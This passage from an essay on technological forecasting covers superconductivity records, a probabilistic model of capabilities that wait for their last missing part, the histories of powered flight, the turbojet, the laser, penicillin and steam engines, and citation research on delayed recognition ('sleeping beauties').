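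The 2025 record also started as a prediction. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, put an alloy of lanthanum and scandium between two diamonds with a source of hydrogen and heated it with a laser. About ten attempts at 200 to 250 gigapascals didn't beat the old record, but at around 260 gigapascals they made a material that superconducts at up to 298 kelvin, or 25 °C. They saw its resistance fall to zero, and a magnetic field lowered the transition temperature, as expected for a superconductor. The samples were too small for the other standard test, which checks whether the material expels magnetic fields.

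Friday's line was therefore about 800 years too pessimistic, so long as nobody minds a pressure 2.6 million times that of the atmosphere.

The plateau at ordinary pressure ended in March 2026, when Deng and colleagues, a group that includes Chu, got the mercury oxide from 1993 to superconduct at 151 kelvin. They squeezed it to 18.9 gigapascals, cooled it to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly released the pressure. The sample kept most of the improvement from the squeezing, and they think that strain or defects in the crystal hold it in this state. In August, *Superconducting Temperature Record Set At Ambient Pressure* (Posch, 2026) still listed this as the record.

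A forecaster using Korzekwa's pattern would watch a small advance like this 18-degree gain after 33 flat years, but nobody can say yet whether a bigger one will follow. The improved state is fragile. It lasted at least three days in one sample kept at 77 kelvin, but another sample's transition temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvin after it warmed to room temperature. A different sample showed possible superconductivity at 172 kelvin, and the group has tried and failed to get it back.

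## How an advance waits for the last missing part

Performance can stay flat while the technology behind it improves, because many capabilities need several parts at once. A flying machine needs wings, a light engine and a means of control, and with only two of them it stays on the ground or crashes. Engineers can improve the wings and engine for years without making flights any longer.

A field's *headline measure* is the performance figure people publicly judge it by, such as the distance flown. A *component measure* is a performance figure for one part or intermediate step, such as an engine's weight per horsepower.

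### A model with four parts

This model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real technology. Suppose a capability needs four parts, a separate group works on each, and each part arrives after a random wait averaging 10 years. The waits are independent and exponentially distributed, so a missing part always has the same chance of arriving in the next year (about 9.5%), however long people have worked on it.

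While all four are missing, any of them could come first, so the first arrives after 10/4 = 2.5 years on average. The second takes another 10/3 years, the third 10/2, and the fourth 10. The average total is

10 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 20.8 years

The third part arrives after 10.8 years on average. The field then has three of its four parts, but only about half of the average total wait has passed. The last part takes another 10 years on average, the same as the average wait for any single part at the start. There is a 10% chance that it arrives within about a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23.

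The effect is stronger when a capability needs more parts. With 100 parts, the capability takes 52 years on average. Half of the parts arrive in the first 7 years and 90 within 23, but the last ten take another 29.

The wait also grows if one part is harder than the others, because the hard one will probably come last. If one of the four parts takes 40 years on average and the other three still take 10, the hard part has a 66% chance of being last. On average, three parts are in place after about 15 years and the fourth takes about 30 more.

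All this assumes that people never change what they work on. Suppose instead that when a part arrives, the people who worked on it move to the parts still missing, and that a part's chance of arriving rises in proportion to the effort spent on it. Each of the four waits then averages 2.5 years, so the capability takes an average of 10 years instead of 20.8. If four times the effort only doubles the pace, the last wait averages 5 years instead of 2.5.

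If a forecaster knows only that three of four parts are in place, the average wait for the last one could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 years. It would help much more to know which part is missing, and whether the people who could supply it know it is missing.

### Useless parts and slow parts

Some parts are nearly useless until others arrive. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, showed this with 56,498 recipes that use a total of 381 ingredients. A cook with only a third of the ingredients can make about 597 of the recipes, or 1%. Recipes with more ingredients are the least likely to be possible, because the cook is more likely to be missing at least one.

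Cayenne appears in 7,950 of the recipes and cocoa in 4,801, so cayenne is more useful in the full kitchen. But the cayenne recipes need 10.6 ingredients on average, while the cocoa recipes need only 7.2. Cocoa is more useful in the small kitchen, where about 86 of its recipes (1.8%) can still be made, compared with about 40 of the cayenne recipes (0.5%).

Fink and colleagues found the same kind of reversal, but more often, in the tools that companies use to build software. They argue that when a part becomes useful, people tend to attribute it to luck. A precursor can therefore go unused without anyone having made a mistake, because the people who thought it useless were right at the time.

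In other technologies, a part that improves slowly holds back overall progress but doesn't stop it, because the parts' contributions add up. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modelled the cost of a product as the sum of the costs of its components. At each step, an engineer picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it. The engineer keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. A change that affects many components is less likely to succeed because it has to lower the combined cost of all of them.

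In the long run, cost falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd*))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and d* is the size of the smallest cluster through which an engineer can improve the slowest-improving component. If γ is 1, halving the cost takes four times as many attempts when d* is 2, and sixteen times as many when d* is 4.

When several components are equally slow to improve, the total cost falls fairly smoothly. When one is much slower than the rest, it comes to make up most of the cost, and the total then stays flat for long periods, with occasional large drops. If that component accounts for 90% of the cost, halving its cost saves 45% of the total, while halving the cost of everything else saves 5%.

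After a large drop, the other components matter again for a while, and the total can improve faster than its long-run rate. This would produce a pattern like the one Grace observed, in which jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The formula agrees with McNerney and colleagues' simulations, but that doesn't show that bottlenecks caused the jumps in Grace's data.

### Powered flight

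In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley described an aircraft with fixed wings. He had realized that a bird's wings do two jobs, lifting and propelling, and that a machine could use separate parts for each. More than a century passed before anyone had a practical aeroplane.

For most of that time, the distance flown barely increased. *The Invention of the Airplane*, by Bradshaw and Lienert, collects the distances flown by 85 gliders and powered craft between 1809 and 1909. Of the 39 craft tested up to 1906 that were not built by Wilbur and Orville Wright, only four flew more than 300 feet. Bradshaw's *Invention and Artificial Intelligence* reports that, excluding the Wrights, the trend in distance sloped slightly downwards from 1799 to 1905.

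The distances are somewhat uncertain. Bradshaw puts the best glide by anyone else at about 100 metres, but Wilbur Wright credited the German engineer Otto Lilienthal with a few glides of more than 1,000 feet, about three times as far. Glide length also depends on the hill and the wind.

Engines improved quickly over the last part of this period. In September 1901 Octave Chanute told fellow engineers that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years, an improvement of about 13% a year. Engines that burned gas or petrol had come down to 12.5 to 15 pounds.

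Chanute was introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and considered the first two largely solved. Hiram Maxim's four-ton steam-powered craft rose two feet off its track in 1894, broke a guard rail and never ran again. Samuel Langley's unpiloted model flew 4,200 feet in 1896 but had no means of steering, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

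Lilienthal had worked seriously on balance. He made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, controlling the craft by shifting his body, and died after a fall in 1896. The Wrights calculated that these glides added up to only about five hours in the air. Wilbur told engineers that "the age of flying machines will have arrived" once somebody had solved balancing and steering.

Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flight 27 months after Wilbur's lecture. But a few weeks before the lecture, as he left North Carolina after that summer's trials, Wilbur had predicted that people would fly someday but not in the brothers' lifetime, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. His forecast was wrong by decades, even though he knew the field as well as anyone alive and was about to supply the missing part himself.

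His list of what was missing was also incomplete. By Bradshaw and Lienert's account, the brothers had largely solved the control problem in 1899, using a five-foot kite with wings that twisted. They were discouraged in 1901 because their glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted.

In Dayton, Ohio, the Wright brothers built wind tunnels and tested small model wings. Bradshaw and Lienert say they tested fifty designs in three weeks, while Bradshaw later gives a range of 80 to 200. The tests showed that the accepted figure for lift was wrong and that long, thin wings work better than short, broad ones. The brothers' 1902 glider had better wings and could be steered in all three directions. They then used the same method to find the best shape for a propeller.

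Bradshaw thinks the Wrights progressed and their rivals didn't because the Wrights tested parts separately. Most inventors built a complete craft, took it to a field and measured how far it went. When a flight was short, they couldn't tell whether the wings, the frame, the balance or the pilot was at fault. Bradshaw and Lienert count almost 13 million possible craft from just nine design choices, such as the number of wings and the position of the tail. An inventor who tests a wing by itself and finds it bad can rule out every craft that uses it.

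In the model's terms, the Wrights could see which part was missing and worked on it. In 2005, Bradshaw complained that when a new AI system beats an older one by 2% on a single database, nobody can tell which of its components caused the improvement.

The details of the Wrights' craft, which other inventors had been missing, became public in 1906. Others copied them, and by 1909 several could fly about as far as the Wrights.

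Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, guessed before seeing any data that people would fly soon after engines could produce as much power for their weight as bird muscle. A research assistant then collected figures for historical engines, and flight did come at about the time they reached that level. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade when it was invented.

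He also changes the model by allowing a surplus of one part to make up for a shortage of another. Even a crude, inefficient design could fly, he says, if its engines were a hundred times as powerful for their weight. He suggests that more computing power could similarly reduce the need for new ideas in AI, but he calls the aeroplane only weak evidence for this.

Both sides have a point, since Bradshaw is explaining why the Wrights succeeded and Kokotajlo is explaining roughly when flight arrived. But Kokotajlo's account doesn't easily explain the flat record. Maxim had enough power to leave the ground in 1894, and in the next eleven years nobody outside the Wrights' workshop made sustained progress, even though engines kept improving. Without the Wrights, somebody else might still have flown by about 1910, but these data can't settle that.

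For a forecaster in 1901, engine weight was a better guide than flight distance. It had improved sixfold in fifteen years and was approaching a level with an obvious natural comparison. But the forecaster could not have used it to predict the year of the breakthrough, because engine weight did not reflect problems with control or errors in tables of lift.

### The turbojet

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine. The turbine drives the compressor, and the remaining energy leaves in the exhaust and pushes the aircraft forward. If the compressor uses more power than the turbine supplies, the engine can't run.

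A simplified textbook calculation shows how good the parts have to be. Ignoring smaller losses, the engine can keep itself running only if

compressor efficiency × turbine efficiency > (T₁ ÷ T₂) × r^0.286

where T₁ is the temperature of the incoming air, T₂ is the temperature of the gas entering the turbine (both in kelvin), and r is the factor by which the compressor raises the pressure. With air at 288 kelvin, gas at 1,000 kelvin and a pressure ratio of 4, the right-hand side is 0.43. If the compressor and turbine are equally efficient, each must therefore be at least 65% efficient.

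An engineer who improved the efficiency of both the compressor and the turbine from 50% to 60% would still have no working engine, but going from 70% to 80% would triple the power left over. The efficiency needed also depends on the turbine's material. If its blades can stand only 800 kelvin, both parts have to reach 73%. Better alloys can therefore make up for a worse compressor, much as Kokotajlo supposes that a better engine can make up for a worse aircraft.

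The basic idea behind the jet engine lay dormant for about 45 years. How It Works' *How has the jet engine evolved?* recounts that Charles Parsons described what was essentially a gas turbine in his 1884 steam turbine patent. In 1926 A. A. Griffith published a paper on compressors with blades shaped like small wings, which helped make efficient compressors practical. Frank Whittle, a young English pilot, proposed a turbojet to the Air Ministry in 1929, was turned down, and applied for a patent in January 1930.

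Whittle's patent combined a compressor of the kind Griffith had studied with a centrifugal one, which flings air outwards from a spinning wheel. Whittle later concentrated on the centrifugal type because it was simpler. Switching to a simpler part is another way to deal with a missing one, and it is hard to forecast. Someone waiting for the more difficult compressor to become good enough would have expected the turbojet later than it came.

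In Germany, Hans von Ohain began work on a jet engine in 1933 without knowing of Whittle's design. EBSCO's *Jet Engine Technology* dates Whittle's patent to 1932 and von Ohain's to 1936. Two people are more likely to invent the same thing within a few years of each other if the parts have recently become available to both.

The same parts still limit jet engines. Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025) quotes Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, on why only a handful of companies make commercial ones. The engines need extremely efficient compressors and materials that can survive extreme heat, and they have to run for tens of thousands of hours between overhauls.

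In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found that for 105 of them (55%), more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. For 72 (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close.

Potter's generous definition includes Wilhelm Ostwald's failed attempt to make ammonia, and a transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 but almost certainly couldn't have built with the materials of the time. Potter also quotes much lower estimates from the economist Matt Clancy, who tentatively puts an invention's chance of being reinvented within ten years at about 8%. Potter suspects that his own figure is higher because important problems attract more people. If so, we can infer little about ordinary inventions from his figure, but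 it does suggest that someone usually notices when the parts for an important one are nearly all there.

### When a delay needs explaining

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, thinks that most inventions that seem to have come late need no special explanation. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, he starts counting the delay only once an invention is technically possible and somebody is willing to pay what it costs.

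Even after the last missing part exists, people have to think of the idea, find money and time, and work through their failures. Crawford isn't surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for anything earlier. He was once puzzled that navies didn't use flags to send messages until the late 1700s. Then he learned that sailors needed telescopes on board to read flags at a distance, so the delay was much shorter than he had thought.

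Crawford asks for different evidence depending on the claim. In another essay, *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, he says the best case that an invention was impossible before some date has four features: people badly wanted it, several had tried to make it, their versions fell measurably short on something important, and a new technology then made up the difference.

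Crawford's example is the computer. The electronic ENIAC of 1945 multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, which used mechanical relays. He concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. He is unsure whether it took another 38 years because builders needed more reliable tubes or just a good idea.

Crawford thinks a historian has to check every part, material and manufacturing process before claiming that an invention could have come much earlier. He once described the wooden forerunner of the bicycle as made entirely from ancient technologies, but a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer.

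Crawford's theory seems impossible to disprove. He writes that he can't immediately think of a delay it doesn't account for, and one reader replied that social restrictions could explain any delay. The theory would be easier to test if someone set the rules first and then applied them to a whole list of inventions.

### How late are inventions?

Potter did something close to this in May 2026, when he returned to his list of 190 inventions and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, how much earlier each could have been built. It gave dates for 166 of them. For 64%, the earliest plausible date was within 50 years of the real one. Potter also used a stricter test, the date by which the invention would have been "straightforward" to build, and 90% were built within 50 years of that date.

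The gaps were shorter for inventions made after 1900. Missing technology held inventions back more often than missing science did. If that's right, a forecaster should usually pay more attention to measures of component technology than to scientific discoveries.

The study's 64% figure only loosely supports the four-part model's assumption that the capability appears as soon as the last part does. By that figure, about 60 of the 166 inventions came more than half a century after they first became plausible, and about 17 did even by the stricter test. The large difference between the two percentages also shows how much the result depends on what "could have been built" means.

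Potter published the full prompt and the model's answer for every invention, so others can check them. The economist Alex Tabarrok discusses one in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*. The aeroplane was missing an engine with enough power for its weight. Such an engine supposedly arrived around 1880, which would make the late 1880s the earliest feasible time for powered flight, only about 15 years before the Wrights flew.

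That date may be too early. According to Chanute, the lightest steam engine in about 1886 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, six times as much as the best in 1901. He may have overlooked some experimental engines, but if he was roughly right, powered flight became feasible in the 1890s and the Wrights were hardly late. The error would not change Potter's percentages, since both dates are well within 50 years of 1903, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to forecast the decade.

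The method has other weaknesses. The model was trained on histories that give each invention's date and present earlier developments as steps towards it, so it may place the earliest possible date too close to the real one. The list leaves out anything that was possible before 1970 but that nobody had yet built, so it misses some of the longest delays. Since Wikipedia's editors chose inventions for their importance, the results may not apply to less important ones, for which demand was weaker.

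Tabarrok finds it reassuring that people make most useful technologies fairly soon after they become possible. He lists some exceptions, with the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning as quite late. The laser may be another, since the American Institute of Physics says scientists could have built one in the 1930s. In such cases the parts already existed, and a forecaster could not have used any measure of them to predict when somebody would put them together.

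## Why early advances go unnoticed

Some inventions, possibly including the laser, came late even though all their parts already existed. A common explanation is that people overlooked an early result they could have used. Famous stories are a poor test of this explanation because people mostly tell the ones in which the result turned out to matter. Citations between papers allow a broader test.

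A typical paper's citations peak within a few years and then decline, but some papers get hardly any for years and then a great many. Van Raan, a physicist at Leiden University who studies citation records, named these papers "sleeping beauties" in *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004). He calls the quiet years a paper's sleep and the sudden rise its awakening.

### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, score each paper with a *beauty coefficient*, B. On a graph of yearly citations, they draw a straight line from the year the paper came out to its best year. B depends on how far the actual citations fall below that line:

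B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = t_m, of (ℓ_t − c_t) ÷ max(1, c_t)

Here t is the paper's age in years, c_t is the number of citations it received at that age, and t_m is the age at which it received the most. The height of the line is ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t ÷ t_m, where c_m is the number of citations in that peak year. Dividing by c_t makes a shortfall count for less in years when the paper received several citations. The "max" avoids dividing by zero.

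Take an invented paper that receives 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and then 20 citations a year:

| Age | Citations | Height of line | Shortfall | Shortfall ÷ max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to B = 29. The awakening year is the year when citations are furthest below the line. Here that is age 4, just before the jump. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores 0, while one with no citations until it gets 20 in its fiftieth year scores 490.

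Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences, published over more than a century. Most scores are low, and higher scores are progressively rarer, with no gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, so the invented paper nearly qualifies after a wait of only five years. The top thousand papers all score at least 318.

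Twelve of the fifteen highest-scoring papers have an awakening year more than fifty years after publication. In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson showed how to find the line or plane that passes closest to a cloud of data points. This is the basis of principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce many measurements to a few. His paper has a score of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Their paper has a score of 2,258 and an awakening year of 1994.

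Recognition often came from other disciplines. About 80% of the top thousand papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field.

These fifteen cases are not independent, though. The growth of nanotechnology may have awakened several of the papers at once. Thirteen awakened between 1994 and 2007, and several are about surfaces, droplets or fine particles. One is a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, which became much more useful after physicists isolated graphene in 2004.

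A high score doesn't always mean neglect, either. As the literature grows, a paper that keeps a constant share of all citations gets more of them every year. Suppose a paper starts with one citation a year, and its annual count grows by 3% a year, roughly as fast as medical publishing has grown. After a century it would score about 98, well inside the top 1%, although nobody had neglected or rediscovered it.

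Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, asked whether awakenings could be due to chance. Ke and colleagues' results suggest that the extreme ones are not. The researchers randomly swapped citations among 385,000 physics papers while keeping each paper's total the same. No paper in the shuffled records scored above 30, while one real paper scored 1,722.

### The odds of an awakening

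Van Raan used fixed cut-offs instead of a continuous score. Among about a million articles published in 1988, he found 41 that "slept" for ten years, with at most one citation a year, and then received 21 to 30 citations over the next four years. The number of papers that awaken like this is inversely proportional to the length of the sleep raised to the power 2.7, so doubling the sleep cuts the number by a factor of about 6.5. Nearly all sleeping papers stay asleep, so almost as many are left to awaken after ten years as after five. The chance that any one of them awakens therefore falls about as steeply as the number that do.

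In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, a later study of physics, van Raan (2015) started with about 1.04 million papers that had received at most one citation a year for ten years. Only 389 of them, or 1 in 2,700, averaged at least five a year over the next ten, and five citations a year is a much lower threshold than a breakthrough. More than half of the Sleeping Beauties he found were application-oriented. As he told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, most unnoticed papers stay unnoticed because they aren't interesting.

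Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, found that the number of medical Sleeping Beauties had come to fall more steeply with length of sleep. In the early 1980s, the number fell about threefold when the length of sleep doubled. By about 2000, it fell eightfold. The drop became steeper because awakenings after five years increased faster than awakenings after ten. Between 1980–84 and 1998–2002, the number of papers that awakened after five years rose from 291 to 1,568, while the number that awakened after ten rose from 75 to 194. Van Raan and Winnink think the most likely reason for the steeper drop is that long sleeps have become rarer, but their own counts don't support this, because even the ten-year awakenings increased faster than medical publishing as a whole.

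Recent attempts to predict which overlooked papers will later gain attention have had limited success. *Predicting Sleeping Beauty Coefficients Based on ts2net Model* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the early citations of 89,681 computer science papers to predict their beauty coefficients. The best model had an error of 31% and was less accurate for papers that went unnoticed for a long time, which are the ones forecasters most need help with.

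In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), Kedrick, Yang and colleagues mapped which scientific concepts appeared together across 34 million papers. They looked for papers that directly joined two concepts previously linked only through a chain of others. The new link closed the chain into a ring, with no links across the middle. Leonard Adleman did this in 1994 when he used DNA molecules to solve a route-finding problem.

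Papers that make a new connection get 6.1% fewer citations in their first five years than papers that don't, but 31.4% more over twenty years, pulling ahead after about eight. This supports the idea that unusual combinations take time to catch on, but a 6% difference in averages is far too small to identify a particular paper by its early citations. Adleman's paper, for example, had 253 citations within five years.

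Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured how improbable language models found the abstracts of more than two million papers. The papers were published just after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorized them. The most surprising papers got fewer early citations and were more common among both the most celebrated and the most dismissed work. High surprise may therefore indicate where expert judgement is least reliable, but not whether experts overrate or underrate a paper. The papers are also too recent to know which will be recognized late.

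### Two halves of the laser

Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, list several proposed reasons why research is neglected, including the number of papers published, authors who promote their work badly, and authors with low standing. None of these explains why Einstein's idea for amplifying light took so long to lead to the laser. A better explanation is that few people knew both of the things needed to build one.

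In 1917 Einstein worked out that light can make an energized atom release its extra energy as more light, in step with the light that triggered it. Physicists call this *stimulated emission*. Absorption normally outweighs it because most atoms are in a low-energy state. Amplifying light requires more atoms in the high-energy state than in the low one. An amplifier becomes a steady source if the light passes back and forth through the atoms and gets stronger with each pass.

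By the 1920s physicists knew about stimulated emission, but few of them worked on amplifiers. Radio engineers knew how to feed an amplifier's output back into it to produce a steady wave, but few of them knew quantum theory. Charles Townes knew about both, because he had designed radar systems during the Second World War and then used microwaves to study molecules.

In 1954 Townes and two colleagues at Columbia University built the first working *maser*, a device that uses stimulated emission to amplify microwaves. Four years later he and Arthur Schawlow explained how to do the same with light. Maiman built his ruby laser in 1960, only six years after the maser, which had itself come 37 years after stimulated emission was predicted.

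Nobody built a laser in the 1930s partly because the relevant knowledge was divided between two fields. But even a person who knew both fields in 1930 might have had no reason to build one. Lamp makers had little interest in peak intensity, and according to AI Impacts, someone reportedly described the laser as a solution in search of a problem even after it worked.

The journal *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's report of the first working laser. Simon Pasternack, the editor who made the decision, said that Maiman had just published an article on how ruby responds to light, and the new paper seemed to be more of the same. Pasternack missed the breakthrough because he knew about its precursor. Some people have instead blamed an announcement by the *Physical Review* that it was receiving too many papers on masers and would turn down any more. The rejection caused little delay, as *Nature*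 published a short account that August.

Zhao and colleagues looked for combinations of ideas that had gone unnoticed. Among 51,613 pairs of papers that later authors often cited together, they found 1,196 (about 2%) that hardly anyone had cited together for at least ten years. These pairs involve 1,267 papers, of which only 128 were Sleeping Beauties themselves. Two well-known papers can therefore form an unnoticed combination, which a forecaster who looks only for neglected papers will miss.

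### Discoveries that don't connect to anything

In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery *premature* if nobody could connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was the discovery that genes are made of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another. Many biochemists believed DNA was a monotonous molecule with its four chemical bases in equal amounts, so they couldn't see how it could carry genetic information.

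Mir and Ausloos (2025) note in *Forsaking your own* that Wyatt, a critic of Stent, thought the delay in this case was purely technical. There was certainly a technical doubt, since traces of protein might have remained in Avery's samples. The dispute matters to a forecaster, who would watch for a new fact connecting the discovery to the rest of biology if it was premature, but for a more convincing experiment if the obstacle was technical.

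Biologists had both within eight years. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the bases differ between species, so DNA was not a uniform repeat of the four bases. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that viruses infect bacteria mainly by injecting DNA. The order of events therefore doesn't show who was right.

Van Raan's most extreme Sleeping Beauty is a clearer example of prematurity. In 1986 Larry Romans published a version of supergravity, a theory that extends Einstein's account of gravity, in ten dimensions. The paper received no citations from other researchers for ten years and then 64 in the next four. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski found the same phenomenon by a different route in string theory, which gave physicists a use for Romans's version. A colleague then remembered the paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

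### Penicillin from 1928 to 1940

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He published the result the next year and named the active substance penicillin. He knew that it killed many dangerous bacteria and didn't seem to harm animals, but no one showed that it could cure an infected animal until 1940.

Fleming's tests suggested that penicillin acted slowly and soon disappeared from the blood, which made it look unpromising as a drug to inject. He proposed it as an antiseptic for wounds and as a laboratory tool for killing unwanted bacteria so that others could grow, and bacteriologists did use it in the laboratory this way. Fleming apparently never tried the decisive experiment of injecting it into infected mice.

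Many doctors also doubted that any chemical could cure ordinary bacterial infections from inside the body. The sulfa drugs, which came into use from 1935, showed that one could. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying penicillin at Oxford in the late 1930s. In May 1940 their group gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive.

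The delay was due partly to mistaken beliefs and partly to the difficulty of isolating penicillin, which breaks down easily. The chemist Harold Raistrick tried to isolate it in the early 1930s and gave up. The Oxford group succeeded partly because Norman Heatley found a way to extract it without destroying it, and partly because they could freeze-dry it. If Fleming had tested his crude extract on a mouse in 1929, it might have been too weak to cure the animal, and the failure could have strengthened the mistaken belief.

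Penicillin's reputation in the 1930s was a poor guide for forecasters, because nobody had done the experiment that would have justified it. A forecaster would have learned more by asking whether anyone had tested penicillin for the purpose that mattered, and whether the result for sulfa drugs had made such a test more attractive.

### Did specialists really overlook these advances?

Several of these advances were noticed when they appeared. Niels Bohr replied to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper within months, in the same journal and under the same title. Physicists knew the argument well, but most had little use for it until researchers developed quantum computing and quantum cryptography decades later. The paper's few citations in the intervening years are evidence that few people built on it, not that few had heard of it.

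Statisticians and psychologists were using Pearson's method long before 2002. Harold Hotelling developed it independently in 1933 and named it principal component analysis. Some of the later citations probably come from scientists who learned the method elsewhere and wanted to credit Pearson.

Specialists sometimes know about a precursor but haven't seen, or haven't tested, what it will later be good for. Stimulated emission was standard physics, and by 1960 journals had more papers on masers than they wanted. Chargaff took up DNA because of Avery's paper. When Chain became interested in penicillin, he found that his laboratory already had a culture of Fleming's mould.

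Even the standard example of a neglected genius, Gregor Mendel, is disputed. Biologists supposedly ignored his work on heredity in peas from 1865 until 1900, but Eugene Garfield, who founded the main index of scientific citations, argued in 1970 that this neglect was exaggerated.

Some of the obscurity comes afterwards, when people give most of the credit to one person. Mir and Ausloos cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who found that when scientists dispute who was first, the one with the higher standing tends to win. Public attention can also concentrate credit, as it did with penicillin. In 1942 Fleming's superior, Almroth Wright, claimed the credit for Fleming in a letter to *The Times*, while Florey avoided reporters. Fleming, Florey and Chain shared a Nobel Prize in 1945, but Fleming became far more famous, and Heatley is still little known.

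The number of precursors a researcher counts depends on which event is treated as the breakthrough. Fleming's 1928 discovery of penicillin is a precursor that lay dormant for twelve years if the breakthrough was the cure of 1940, but if the discovery was itself the breakthrough, the Oxford work is just its development. A researcher who picks breakthroughs by fame will therefore get a different count depending on whose name became attached to each breakthrough.

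Some early advances really are overlooked. In 1897 Ernest Duchesne, a French medical student, reported in his thesis that a mould had protected guinea pigs from otherwise deadly bacteria. Hardly anyone noticed until penicillin was famous. But it is doubtful that his mould produced penicillin, because he used typhoid bacteria, which penicillin doesn't kill well. Later writers may have called him a precursor because they knew about penicillin's later success.

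A better-documented case is Garfield's own 1980 article on what he called delayed recognition. Other researchers cited it only ten times in the next 25 years, although he was one of the best-known people in his field. In 2004 he and Wolfgang Glänzel concluded that delayed recognition was largely a myth, because nearly all important papers from 1980 had been well cited within five years. Van Raan published his Sleeping Beauties article the same year, without citing Garfield, and research on the subject grew quickly under the new name. Mir and Ausloos calculate that Garfield's article remained little cited until 2007, which makes it a Sleeping Beauty by van Raan's definition.

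Whether a result counts as neglected also depends on whose attention a researcher measures. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, studied 919,000 papers cited in US patents. The papers that inventors recognized latest were mostly not the ones that scientists recognized latest, and more than 6,000 had no citations from other papers. Van Raan and Winnink found that a rapidly growing share of medical Sleeping Beauties were cited in patents before scientists took them up. A forecaster who looks only at the scientific literature could therefore think an advance is dormant when companies are already using it.

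## Weak first versions, thresholds, and whether a jump gives warning

People can also notice a new technology at once and still underrate it, because the first version usually works badly. Korzekwa gives several examples. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too faint to photograph for publication.

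His explanation is that most design changes improve a machine in one respect and make it worse in others. An inventor who wants to reach a milestone therefore gives up everything except the one property that has to work. Someone who insists on a practical machine from the start has a harder problem and can't learn from crude prototypes. Maiman, for example, used a design that was easier to build and beat rivals who were working on lasers with more obvious uses.

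### Steam engines

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698 and advertised it as "The Miner's Friend". Steam filled a vessel, cold water on the outside condensed the steam, and the resulting vacuum sucked water up from below. Fresh steam then pushed the water higher. Suction can't lift water more than about 10 metres, and pushing it much further required steam pressures that boilers of the time couldn't safely hold, so the pump was nearly useless in deep mines.

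In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a piston engine at a coal mine near Dudley in England. Steam condensed inside the cylinder, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. This needed only low-pressure steam, so it avoided the problem with boilers. But the cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, and the next stroke wasted most of its steam reheating the metal. The engine turned less than 1% of the coal's energy into work. Newcomen had given up fuel economy and smooth motion to get a pump that could drain a deep mine. The engine was worth running at a coal mine, where fuel cost almost nothing, but few other businesses could afford to run one.

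James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, let the cylinder stay hot. Engineers compared engines by how many pounds of water they could lift one foot with a bushel of coal. A typical Newcomen engine of 1769 lifted about 5.5 million pounds, John Smeaton's improved version reached 9.5 million in 1772, and Watt's engines reached about 20 million later in the 1770s. The first steam locomotive ran in 1804.

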